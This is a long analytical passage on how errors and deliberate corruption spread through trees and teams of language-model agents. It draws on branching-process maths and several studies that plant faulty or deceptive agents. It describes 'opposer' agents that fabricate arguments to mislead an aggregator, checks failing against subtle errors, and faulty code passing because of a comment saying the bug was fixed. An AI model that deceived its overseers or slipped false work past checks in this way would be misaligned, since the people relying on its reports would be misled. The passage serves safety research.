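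Real trees have a limited number of levels. If q is 0.3 and the girder node is compromised, an average of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 of the 111,111 nodes in its branch are compromised, counting the girder node and the five levels below it. The average number of compromised nodes triples at each level while the total number of nodes grows tenfold, so corruption can keep growing while affecting a smaller and smaller share of the tree.

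*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents whose behaviour goes wrong because of what they read, while the underlying model stays the same. If the agents run on different models, one number is not enough, so the paper uses a table of how many agents of each kind are affected by one agent of a given kind. Suppose two models alternate from level to level in a tree. A compromised node compromises three children on average if it runs the first model, and 0.2 if it runs the second. Over two levels, the number of compromised nodes is multiplied on average by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the compromise dies out even though it grows at every other level. According to the paper, R can't be read directly off a benchmark that measures harm after one step. It has to be estimated from the system in use, because repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can move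 the threshold.

In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how errors lead to other errors within a single model's reasoning. They used language models to mark the errors and to judge which earlier error, if any, had led to each one. In Qwen3-8B's first solutions to problems from a hard maths competition, an original error and the errors it led to, directly or indirectly, formed a family of 7.1 errors on average, compared with 2.1 in a set of easy school problems. If a branching process produced these families, R would be about 0.86 for the hard problems and 0.52 for the easy ones.

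A figure below 1 doesn't show that the errors were dying out by themselves, because any family of errors that has stopped growing gives one, even if it stopped only because the model finished writing. A more useful finding is that correcting the original error slowed the family's growth even after it had led to others, whereas after a later error was corrected, the original could still produce more.

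### Climbing up through answers

A corrupted answer can't multiply on its way up to the root, because each node has only one parent. At each step, it either corrupts the parent's answer or stops there. The danger comes from the number of places where an error can start.

Let s be the chance that a corrupted answer passes one level up. It has to get past the parent's check, which catches it with probability c, and then change the parent's answer, which happens with probability m, so s = (1 − c)m. An error that starts k levels below the root reaches it with probability s^k, and there are b^k nodes at that level. The expected number of corruptions that reach the root is therefore

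ε × (1 + bs + (bs)² + … + (bs)^d).

This is a branching process that starts at the root. On average, bs of the root's children can corrupt its answer, as can (bs)² of its grandchildren, and so on. The table gives the expected number for a tree with ten children per node and an ε of one in a million.

| s | bs | Six levels | Twenty levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.000007 | 0.000021 |
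| 0.2 | 2 | 0.00013 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 111 trillion |

The last row shows the cautious assumption that any failure ruins the root's answer. If bs is below 1, however, the expected number never exceeds ε/(1 − bs), no matter how deep the tree is, so the nodes don't have to be almost perfect. With bs = 0.5, for example, if nodes go wrong 1% of the time, the root would be wrong about 2% of the time, whether the tree has six levels or sixty.

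Corruption at the root also tends to start in different places below and above the threshold. At bs = 0.5, about half of it starts at the root itself and less than 1% starts at the leaves. At bs = 2, about half starts at the leaves.

### How good do the checks have to be?

To keep bs below 1, a parent's checks must satisfy

c > 1 − 1/(bm).

With ten children and m = 0.3, bm is 3, so the checks must catch more than two-thirds of corrupted answers for corruption to die out. This threshold is different for trees with a different bm.

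| Children per node | c needed if m = 0.3 | c needed if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 67% |
| 10 | 67% | 90% |
| 30 | 89% | 97% |

The two columns treat m as fixed, but it can fall as nodes get wider. Under the weakest-link rule, m is about 1/b for an overstated figure. Then bs is 1 − c, which is below 1 if the check catches any overstatements. But under "all must hold", m stays at 1 for a chain of true claims of any length, so wide nodes need excellent checks to keep bs below 1.

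Catching two-thirds of errors is demanding for current models. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong one's. If those rates held in a six-level tree with ten children per node and m = 0.3, bs would be 0.96 for the weak model's errors and 2.5 for the strong model's. At the same error rate ε, the strong model would then cause about 64 times as many corruptions at the root. To cause fewer than the weak model, it would have to make errors less than a sixtieth as often.

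Even this is slightly optimistic, since it assumes that a parent which rejects a wrong answer goes on to get a right one.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula uses one value of s for every error, which can be badly misleading when some errors are easier to catch than others. Suppose half the errors are so obvious that no parent ever accepts them, and the other half pass each level with probability 0.2. The average s is 0.1, which puts a tree with ten children per node exactly at the threshold and predicts 7ε corruptions at the root after six levels. The true figure is the average of ε and 127ε, which is 64ε. The formula misses this because it treats the checks at different levels as independent, when an error that one parent has accepted is more likely to get past the next, which may be a copy of the first.

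Shared blind spots cause corruptions to occur together in rare, large clusters, so an expected number of 0.00013 may mean almost no wrong answers in most trees and thousands in one.

s may also differ between levels. Suppose that it is 0.05 for the parents in the lower half of a six-level tree but 1 for the root and the two levels below it, perhaps because their questions are vague and hard to check. The expected number of corruptions rises from about 2ε to 1,986ε. If the weak checks are in the lower half instead, the number is only about 141ε, because every error from below still has to pass the good checks near the root.

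Finally, the formula considers each error separately, so it misses cases where several children of the same node are wrong together. In the earlier tree that alternates "all must hold" with "any one suffices", such cases are common above the 31.8% threshold, and errors take over. The formula instead predicts that no error from the leaves reaches the root, because each "any" node masks a single wrong answer. The approximation is good when errors are rare and scattered, but poor for a compromised node, whose answer may stop its parent from checking honestly and so raise s for every level above.

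### Results that build on earlier results

So far, each parent has checked only the answer it receives. In *Is This Correct?*, Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022) study checks that trace a claim back through the claims it relies on. They had scientific papers and software libraries in mind, where one mistake can spoil years of later work. Their model has four rules.

1. The process starts with one true result, and new results arrive one at a time. Each builds on a single earlier result that nobody has exposed as false. The chance of choosing a particular result is proportional to one plus its number of unexposed direct followers, so popular results attract more followers.
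2. With probability ε, the new result contains a mistake of its own. Even if it doesn't, it is false if anything it rests on is false.
3. With probability p, the newcomer checks its chain of sources, going back a fixed number of steps. If it finds a mistake or an exposed result, it exposes everything on the path from there to itself.
4. Exposed results get no more followers.

Each check exposes only one path, so other results that rest on the same mistake stay in use until a later check reaches them. The checks *eliminate* errors if every mistake and everything built on it is eventually exposed. An error can *survive* if there is some chance that, at every later time, at least one result built on it is still unexposed.

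Ben-Eliezer and colleagues begin with a simple version in which the first result is a mistake and nobody makes another. Every result is then false, so the only question is whether the checks eventually stop the error from spreading.

| Share of newcomers that check | Depth of check | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 6/7 or more | 5 steps or more | the checks always eliminate the error |
| 1/4 or less | 2 steps or more, even unlimited | the error can survive forever |
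| anything short of all | 2 steps | the error can survive forever |

These figures come from the paper's latest revision, which corrects several errors in the earlier proofs. The revision does not settle what happens between 1/4 and 6/7 with deeper checks, or whether a depth of three or four steps can ever be enough. A share of 6/7 is certainly sufficient, but the true threshold may be much lower.

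When new mistakes keep arriving, enough checking still eliminates them all, for any error rate ε below 1. For example, the paper's conditions imply that if 10% of newcomers make a mistake, it is enough for 87% of all newcomers to check five steps back. The expected number of false results in circulation is then always less than 1.5% of the expected number of true ones. If only 15% of newcomers check, errors can survive no matter how deep the checks go.

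### Why rare or shallow checks fail

The proof about rare checks counts clusters of unexposed results plus their tips, which are results that nobody has built on yet. New results are more likely to build on results that already have followers, so more than half of them build on something other than a tip and thereby add a new tip. A check can remove at most one tip and the top of one cluster. It may also split the cluster into pieces that each need their own check. On average, the count rises by more than 1/2 − 2p with each new result, so it tends to grow whenever p is below 1/4. Deeper checks don't change this, because even a check that goes all the way back exposes only one path.

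Shallow checks fail because correct reasoning can rest on a false result further back than the check reaches. Suppose a table of steel strengths has been exposed as false, but a handbook that relies on it is still in circulation, and a design guide builds on the handbook. If a new work builds on the guide and is checked two steps back, the check covers only the guide and the handbook. Both follow correctly from their sources, so the check finds no error. A two-step check reaches the table only if the new work builds directly on the handbook.

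As more work builds on the guide, newcomers become less likely to choose the handbook. After t newcomers, the chance that the next one chooses it is about 1 in t. The wait for someone to choose it varies so much that the average amount of work added in the meantime is infinite. That work contains many more bottlenecks like the handbook, each with a single follower. If each bottleneck counts as a case, and the later bottlenecks that form during its wait count as the cases it causes, this is a branching process with an infinite R.

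Frequent, deep checks succeed because they reach the top of a cluster often enough. The proof gives each false result a weight that doubles with each step from the top of its cluster and grows with its number of followers. A check that exposes the top brings everything that remains at least one step closer to a top, so it more than halves the cluster's weight. When 6/7 of newcomers make five-step checks, these reductions outweigh on average what newcomers add, so the total weight can settle only at zero.

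Deep checks have some value even when they are rare. If a sixth of newcomers check 38 steps back, the error can survive, but the largest false cluster almost certainly becomes a negligible share of all results in the long run. However, the constants in the proof are so large that the bound is uninformative until there are more than 10^17 results.

### Turning the tree upside down

A parent in a tree of answers corresponds to a new result in the model, and its children correspond to the sources that the result builds on. But the branching is reversed, because each new result has one source and may have many followers, while a parent has many children and each child's answer goes to one parent.

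The lesson about depth still holds. The leaf that overlooks the 2019 survey is three steps below the root, so a root that checks only two steps down finds nothing wrong.

Deep checks can require much more work in a tree than in the model. In the model, a five-step check looks at five sources. In a tree with ten children per node, the five levels below the root contain 111,110 nodes. Following one random path down means checking only five of them, but it has only a one-in-100,000 chance of reaching a particular node on the fifth level.

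The model fits much better where one item in a tree has many dependants. A false premise in a subquestion is one example, because each question below has a single parent question and may repeat the premise. A shared notebook is another. If somebody strikes out a false figure for rust, other entries that relied on it remain, and new nodes may copy those without seeing the original. A single tree ends after d levels, but a notebook may stay in use for years, so it makes sense to ask whether an error in it can survive forever.

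The model still differs from real trees in two ways. In the model, a mistake makes everything built on it false, and a check that reaches a mistake always detects it.

### Several premises and unreliable checks

*Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2023) relaxes some of these assumptions. A result may now have several premises, and it is false if any of them is false. A new result's premises may be chosen at random, by popularity, or by many rules in between. An adversary adds some of the results, choosing their premises and whether they contain a mistake. Checks that are frequent and deep enough still eliminate every mistake, as long as the adversary adds only a small share of the results.

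The proof still holds when checks miss some mistakes, as long as the product of p and the probability that a check recognises a mistake is high enough. For example, if p had to be 90% with perfect checks, it would also be enough for 95% of newcomers to check and for each check to recognise 95% of mistakes. Checking more often can therefore make up for somewhat poorer checks, but not for checks that recognise only half the mistakes, even if every newcomer checks.

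In this model, extra premises make shallow checks more effective, even though they add ways to be wrong, because the checks search outward for the nearest false source and each extra premise is another route to one. If new results tend to build on popular ones, two-step checks never guarantee that corruption is eliminated when each result has one premise, but they can when each has at least three. With two premises, three steps can be enough.

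This is less encouraging for trees of answers, because extra routes help most when everything nearby is already false and every route leads to a mistake. In a mostly correct tree, most routes lead to correct answers, and a two-step search with ten children per node has to cover up to 110 answers.

Errors can survive at any depth of checking if newcomers make mistakes more often than they check (p < ε). They can also survive if a result's attraction grows at least as fast as the cube of its number of followers. Brandenberger and colleagues conjecture that a sharp boundary separates survival from elimination, and their simulations, with 20 runs of up to 2,000 steps at each setting, suggest the same. Even the intuitive claim that more checking never makes elimination harder has been proved only for the simple version with one premise per result.

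### When any node can meet any other

Most models of epidemics have no tree at all. In a *well-mixed* population, anyone can meet anyone else, again and again. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, wrote down an early version for AI agents. In each round, the agents form random pairs, and one agent in each pair asks the other a question. An asker that carries the infection passes it on with probability β, and every carrier recovers with probability γ. If c(t) is the share of agents that carry it after t rounds, then in a large population

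dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The first term is the rate of new infections, which require a carrier to meet a non-carrier. The factor of 2 appears because only half the agents ask questions in any round. The second term is the rate of recovery. If β is at most 2γ, the infection disappears. If β is greater, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few there were at the start. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, it settles at 75%. Raising γ to 0.4 is just enough to make the infection die out.

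A carrier infects about β/2 others per round at first and stays infected for about 1/γ rounds, so R is β/(2γ) and the threshold is again R = 1. Above the threshold, the infection reaches a fixed share of the well-mixed population, no matter who caught it first. In a plain tree, even above the threshold, the share of compromised nodes falls from one level to the next unless q is 1, and the position of the first compromised node matters a great deal. A shared notebook makes a tree more like the well-mixed population.

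Many systems of AI agents lie somewhere between a tree and a random crowd. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) follows a single false claim through a network of agents that reuse each other's messages. In each round, an agent is more likely to adopt the claim if more of the agents it reads assert it. Models like this can have a threshold below which the claim stops circulating, but staying below it doesn't protect the root of a tree. If answers only travel upward, a claim can't circulate and leaves the tree after at most d steps, but it may leave as part of the root's answer.

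Recovery from a false claim may also be temporary. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) distinguishes agents that have only received a false claim, agents that repeat it, and agents that have rejected it and still have the evidence against it. An agent that loses this evidence becomes vulnerable again. In a plain tree, this happens with every new question. If the root convinces the girder node that the 1994 survey is out of date, a new node that gets the same question tomorrow won't have that correction.

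## What happened when faulty answers were followed through real trees?

Whether corruption dies out depends on s, the chance that a corrupted answer passes one level up, and so far most values of s have been invented. Several research groups have planted faults in real teams of language models, or tracked natural errors through them, and recorded the effect on the final answer. Few of these teams are strictly question-answering trees. Most are chains, committees or layered groups, in which two members may work on the same question or read the same text.

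### Judges who saw one step each

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organisation Ought (2020) tested the idea with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and the subclaims with short quotes, and a second expert added quotes that counted against them. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold, given only what was directly below it. A tree passed if the judges accepted every step.

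The 49 trees had at most two levels below the root and about four steps each. With settings that Ought chose afterwards to keep false claims out, only one of 25 false claims passed, but only 10 of 24 true ones did. If the decisions about different steps were independent, the judges rejected roughly one step in five in the trees for true claims. At that rate, a 30-step argument would pass about once in 500 times. The result was also sensitive to the settings. With another reasonable choice, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed.

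In eight of those nine cases, the judges overlooked that important evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the rest of the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults. The second expert could object only with quotes, and no short quote could show this. A report that a file contains no later survey is hard to check for the same reason.

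### A tree of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built a deeper tree. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries (typically ten to thirteen at a time), and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. The longest books needed three levels below the root.

About 5% of the books got a summary as good as a human one. The other summaries often left out important details or missed the wider context. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* introduces a woman called Laura who has aggressive breast cancer, without explaining who she is. Presumably a true detail from one passage was carried up the tree without its explanation.

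The team saw signs that faults at the bottom of the tree affect the levels above. Extra training on the passages generally led to better summaries one level up. Nodes higher in the tree also received summaries unlike those they had been trained on, because the model below them had changed since then. This mismatch was worse nearer the root, though the team didn't measure by how much. The structure wasn't strictly a tree, because each node also received earlier summaries from its own level, so errors could spread sideways as well as upward. But anyone who doubted an isolated fact in the final summary could trace it down the tree to the original text.

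### Right answers from wrong steps

A final answer can be correct even when steps below it are wrong. *Faith and Fate* (2023) compared the intermediate values that language models wrote down with the true values and sorted the errors into three kinds. The bridge can illustrate all three.

| Kind of error | What happens at the girder node |
|---|---|
| Local | The figures for steel and rust are right, but the node miscalculates and reports 44 t |
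| Propagated | The figure for rust is wrong, and the node calculates correctly from it and reports 44 t |
| Restored | The calculation is wrong, but the node still reports the true 32 t |

Propagated errors were usually more common than local ones. Yet when the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of their correct products came with at least one error in the working. Errors in multiplication are rarely masked, because a wrong digit in the working normally changes the product. *Faith and Fate* interprets these correct products with faulty working as a sign of memorisation, which would mean that the models produced them without relying on their own steps.

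This complicates every experiment with planted errors. When a false sub-answer leaves the root's answer unchanged, the root may not be using its children's answers at all, in which case a useful correction would not have changed its answer either.

### One faulty agent in a small team

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems of two to five agents. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes while seeming to do its job, or intercepted its messages and, by default, replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with faulty ones. The other agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and were not warned about the faulty one.

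Systems in which each agent hands its work to the next lost 23.7 points out of 100 on average. Flat systems, whose members all talk to each other, lost 10.5 points, and hierarchical systems lost 5.5. (The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, but keeps them in first place.)

These hierarchies don't split a question into parts, so their resilience may not carry over to question-answering trees. In one, two debaters argue about the same question and a judge decides. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that receives several versions of the answer from agents doing the same subtask, whereas the root in the bridge example gets only one figure for the girders.

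The comparison is also a little uneven, because one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones ran only on programming tasks, where a faulty agent lowered scores the most. The drop was 22.6 points in programming, compared with 9.9 in maths, 5.4 in judging texts and 4.7 in translation. A single mistake can break a whole program but barely lowers the score of a translation.

Obvious errors did less harm than subtle ones. In three of the systems, the results improved when the share of faulty lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Sometimes a planted error improved the results. In one run, an agent spotted the planted bug and asked for a repair, which also removed a bug from the original code. However, any of the six systems could accept faulty code if it contained a comment that somebody had already fixed the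 bug.

Huang and colleagues also put the fault in the agent that assigns the work instead of the agent that does it. This lowered the programming score further, from 29.3 to 25.3 in one system and from 26.8 to 22.0 in another. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the concern that a corrupted parent can mislead uncorrupted children through its questions.

### A deceiver just below the root

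*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studied a *mixture of agents*, a layered arrangement of language models. Three agents write answers, three more read all of those and write their own, and a final agent, the aggregator, reads the second set and responds. This arrangement resembles a tree with two levels below the root, except that every agent in the first layer has three parents.

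In the main test, the system answered 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator couldn't see the passage, but the honest agents had the passage and the correct answer, and sent up arguments for that answer without naming it. Wolf and colleagues replaced one agent in the second layer with one of two kinds of deceiver. A *promoter* is given a wrong answer instead of the right one and argues for it in good faith. An *opposer* also argues against the right answer and may make things up, so it behaves more like a compromised node.

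With Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator, accuracy was 97.4% when every agent was honest, 96.4% with one promoter and 87.8% with one opposer. A single honest mistake alongside two good reports therefore lowered accuracy by only 1 percentage point, while the opposer lowered it by 9.6 points.

The bridge is more like a second version of the test, in which each agent received a different part of the passage. With a different aggregator, Mixtral-8x22B, one deceptive agent cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. That aggregator scored 37.9% by guessing without help, so the deceptive agent cancelled nearly all of the other five agents' contribution.

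The change of aggregator explains some of the difference between 87.8% and 44.3%, but probably not all of it. When Wolf and colleagues deleted the deceiver's message, along with its share of the passage, accuracy rose by 45.1 points with Mixtral and 25.5 points with Llama, so a missing report was far less harmful than a false one for both aggregators. Llama's gain means that its accuracy with the deceiver present was at most 74.5%, still well below 87.8%. In these runs, however, the opposer also ignored the first layer's messages, which can make it more effective.

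Most worryingly, deceivers did more damage when they were further from the aggregator. Three opposers in the second layer reduced accuracy to 64.2%, but three in the first layer reduced it to 23.2%. Three honest agents sat between the first-layer opposers and the aggregator, each with the full passage and the correct answer, but they failed to stop the false arguments. They had been instructed to take the first layer's messages into account, which may have made them too trusting. Opposers in the second layer did less damage partly because they read honest messages first, which weakened their own arguments. When Wolf and colleagues made them ignore those messages, being closer to the aggregator did make them more harmful.

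### Does a stronger model at the top help?

In the multiple-choice test, a single corrupted answer propagated to the root. One opposer lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter aggregator by 26.4 points and of a 405-billion-parameter aggregator by 7.2 points.

On open-ended questions, larger aggregators gave better answers but lost about as much to the deceiver as small ones. The score is how often a judging model prefers the system's answer to one from a version of GPT-4, adjusted for length. When the deceiver was a 405-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 49.2% to 37.9%, about what the aggregator achieves alone. Smaller deceivers did less damage. Upgrading every node at once therefore strengthens the parent but also any child that goes wrong.

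*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models defer to one another more because they give more coherent and persuasive reasons. It reports that they reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. This agrees with the earlier finding that checkers catch far fewer of a strong model's mistakes. However, the claim is too broad, because Wolf's multiple-choice results are a clear exception.

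### Errors that nobody planted

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that arose by themselves, because planted faults are only as realistic as the experimenter makes them. The study ran nine models from three companies, alone and in teams, on practical tasks such as financial research and software repair, with the same computing budget. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks the results.

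The paper's best-known figures are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These are estimates, based on the records of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. The two kinds of team differ much less in their final answers.

| | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 |
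| Independent team | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 1.01 |

So the coordinator prevented the independent team's losses but only raised the result to that of a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, the amplification figure no longer significantly predicted success. They also used the same figure for each kind of team across all six sets of tasks, so their analysis could hardly separate the effect of amplification from that of the team's other features.

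The coordinator reduced forgetting more than it reduced numerical mistakes. Single agents lost track of earlier information in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Accumulated numerical mistakes fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. A coordinator that has all the reports can fill in missing information, but a slightly wrong number looks just like a right one, as with the 44 t figure for the girders.

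The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With a coordinator, success in financial research rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, because different agents could examine regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, success fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. Each step in that task depends on the one before, and the teams spent their budget on unnecessary subtasks. Most of that loss probably has little to do with errors spreading.

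Natural errors can also shrink as they pass between agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked unsupported and false claims through chains of three agents. The score for such claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, while factual consistency and quality fell slightly at each step.

### Why the rankings disagree

Chains did worst in one of these studies and reduced errors in another. The results for hierarchies are even harder to reconcile. Huang and colleagues found them the most resilient structure, but Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times and, in 15,882 of those runs, interfered with the messages between agents, for example by losing them, cutting them short or corrupting their contents. Flat systems still completed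 53.0% of their tasks, while sequential ones completed 3.3% and hierarchical ones 3.2%.

The explanation seems to be that the most resilient structure in each study gave the deciding agent more than one way to get the information. Zhou and colleagues found that nearly all of the flat system's advantage came from faults in the message that hands an agent's evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. When that message went missing, the flat system succeeded about 66.5 percentage points more often than the other two. When the fault hit an earlier message, such as an instruction or a tool result, the difference was less than 0.7 points. The evidence could still reach the deciding agent by another path in the flat system, and the top agent in Huang's hierarchies had several versions of the answer.

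A plain question-answering tree has no second route unless the designer adds one. The most similar systems here are Zhou's hierarchy and Wolf's mixture with the divided passage, which produced some of the worst results.

A second route helps only if it doesn't carry the same error. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of system, including chains, votes, debates and hierarchies. An error that reached one agent lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on average, depending on the model. The same error in the input shared by all the agents lowered scores by 16 to 27 points.

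The losses from a single planted error look small partly because these systems were often wrong without one, and an error can't spoil an answer that is already wrong. In two of the set-ups, one of the models answered only 34% and 38% of the questions correctly with no planted error.

| Experiment | Structure | Fault | Result at the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | claim trees, two levels, human judges | false root claim | 1 of 25 false claims accepted, 14 of 24 true ones rejected |
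| Huang and colleagues | chain / flat / hierarchy | one faulty agent | loss of 23.7 / 10.5 / 5.5 points |
| Wolf and colleagues | two layers and an aggregator, shared passage | one promoter / one opposer | 97.4% falls to 96.4% / 87.8% |
| Wolf and colleagues | the same, divided passage | one opposer | 92.8% falls to 44.3% |
| Kim and colleagues | independent / centralised team | natural errors | 37.0% / 46.3% success, against 46.6% for one agent |
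| Jamshidi and colleagues | chain of three | natural errors | error score falls from 0.422 to 0.272 |
| Zhou and colleagues | flat / sequential / hierarchical | lost or damaged messages | 53.0% / 3.3% / 3.2% success |
| Yu and colleagues | six kinds of system | one agent's input / shared input | loss of 2–4 / 16–27 points |

The two results for chains can be reconciled because the chains work differently. In Jamshidi's chains, each agent revises the answer it receives, so every step is also a check. In Huang's chains, the agents have different jobs, such as writing a program and testing it. The interceptor also puts new errors into every message from the faulty agent, so an error that somebody corrects can return in the next message.

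The kind of check matters as well. In Huang's programming tasks, code that broke the rules of the language did less damage than code that ran but did the wrong thing. One of the chains was hardly affected by the first kind because it ran the code, which exposed the errors. Zhou and colleagues found something similar with messages. About a fifth of the failures for which they had complete records came with no immediate warning, but when part of a message was missing, that share was 76.2%, because an incomplete message can look normal.

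In 1,457 of Zhou's runs, a fault changed what later agents did, but the system still completed its task. These were about 9% of the runs in which a fault took effect.

### Predicting the root from single nodes

The formula for the probability that a corrupted answer reaches the root multiplies its chances of passing each level. Yu and colleagues tested a related assumption, that measurements of single agents predict the behavior of the whole system. They measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input did, combined these measurements along the path messages take, and compared the prediction with the final output.

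The chained predictions ranked the set-ups well from least to most sensitive, with a rank correlation of about 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Predictions that went straight from the planted error to the final output, ignoring the steps between, averaged 0.47. Chaining helped much less in predicting the size of the effect. Its predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the direct method. A designer could therefore use such measurements to choose between two trees, but not yet to work out how often the root will be wrong. The scale also measures how much a text changed, not whether its answer became false.

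Wolf's results give a rough idea of s. Of the questions the system answered correctly when every agent was honest, it got 1.8% wrong with one promoter, 8.5% with one opposer, and about 48% with one opposer and the divided passage. Suppose, for illustration, that these rates held at every level of a tree with three children per node.

| Fault | s | bs | Chance of climbing six levels |
|---|---|---|---|
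| Promoter, shared passage | 0.018 | 0.05 | about 1 in 30 billion |
| Opposer, shared passage | 0.085 | 0.26 | about 1 in 2.7 million |
| Opposer, divided passage | 0.48 | 1.4 | about 1 in 80 |

The last row is above the threshold of bs = 1, and the others are far below it. But all three rates come from a single step just below the root, and an honest parent that has accepted a false argument may present it more convincingly than the deceiver did. The 23.2% accuracy with three deceivers in the first layer suggests that an extra honest level can protect much less than the multiplication implies.

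### Systems that call themselves

*Recursive language models* are much closer to a real question-answering tree than the mixtures and committees that stand in for one in these experiments. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the model accesses a long text through a programming environment instead of reading it directly. It writes code to examine the text, calls language models on parts of it, and changes its approach after seeing what the code returns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a version in which each call opens a fresh context for one subproblem, may make further calls, and returns only its answer to the parent.

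This is nearly weak HCH with a model in place of the person. If code crashes or returns nothing, the model can detect that and try again, but a wrong number in the right format produces no error message.

A direct test would be to plant a false answer at a chosen depth in a system like this and record which nodes above it change their answers. *From Spark to Fire* sensibly counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if it relies on the claim or repeats it as true, but not if it mentions the claim to reject it. With that rule, an experimenter could see at which level the error stopped and whether a parent rejected it or just didn't use it.

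The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of deep trees. Ought's trees and Wolf's mixture have two levels below the root and the book summaries have three, while the trees people imagine for hard questions have six or more.

Apart from Ought's judges, the nodes in the experiments with planted faults were language models, many of them now old. The tasks had known answers or an agreed way of scoring them, which was necessary to measure the damage. On such tasks, a parent often has some idea of the answer before it hears from its children. Llama-3.1-70B got 46.2% of Wolf's questions right without seeing the passage or any arguments, compared with 25% for random guessing. A parent has less prior knowledge to use on a question that nobody knows how to answer, so it may depend more on its children.

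The planted faults were also fairly mild: false facts, bad code, damaged messages and arguments for wrong answers. None of the deceivers tried to turn the agent that read its message into another deceiver, so we can't estimate from these experiments how often a compromised node would compromise its parent.

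## Which changes to the tree keep corruption from spreading?

Nobody has measured how often a compromised node would compromise its parent, but a designer can still try to make this happen less often. One way is to run several copies of each node and take a vote. This works well against random errors, but a text that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others too. To protect the tree against such texts, the designer has to change what the nodes read.

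### Short messages

A *bandwidth limit*, a cap on how much text may pass between two nodes, should stop most arguments that could change a careful person's goals from spreading, because such arguments probably can't be very short. If the strange text in the inspection file compromises the girder node, the node can't send the whole text on to the root.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of node. A high-bandwidth node has between 15 minutes and a day to answer its question and reads whatever it can in that time. A low-bandwidth node sees only inputs from a limited set, which people can check for attacks beforehand. Christiano informally estimated that the approach would probably be safe at 10^8 questions but not at 10^30, which can be read as a limit on the size of this set. Saunders converted the two figures into lengths.

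| Kind of input | Length at 10^8 | Length at 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Grey pixels with 16 possible shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

A later summary of Christiano's view puts the safe length at about six common words. "How much can the girders bear?" has six words, so it fits if "girders" counts as common. The limit is reasonable for ordinary sentences, but six words chosen freely from a list of 1,000 can make 10^18 different messages, which is well into the uncertain range.

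People could test for attacks at the lower end of that range. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds for a working year produces about 200,000, so ten people produce 2 million. If they look for dangerous questions and find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random choice would, their year of work matches 20 million to 2 billion random questions.

The limit has to cover everything a node reads, including the answers to its subquestions. If a question and ten answers can each take 10^8 forms, the node could face 10^88 combinations. To keep the total to 10^8, we would have to limit each of the 11 messages to about five possible values. The girder node could then report "far too weak" or "borderline", but not "44 t".

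A table that lists the person's reply to each possible input could replace such a limited node. Saunders points out that anyone who doubts a table could solve a problem, however many times the tree uses it, should also doubt that a low-bandwidth tree could.

Limiting the length of each message separately leaves a gap, because a short answer may be able to spread corruption just by making its reader ask another question, as with the advice to find out why the last inspector resigned. Limiting the total amount a node reads closes this gap for that node, but makes its answers very crude.

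The tree might also produce a manipulative argument itself. An outsider with a powerful computer could search for a question that looks harmless but leads the tree to work out such an argument through a series of reasonable steps. One defender of bandwidth limits replied that he was considering only the dangers a tree might meet in its own research, with no AI-assisted attacker able to send it questions. That is a large exception for a system that answers questions from outside or reads documents written by strangers.

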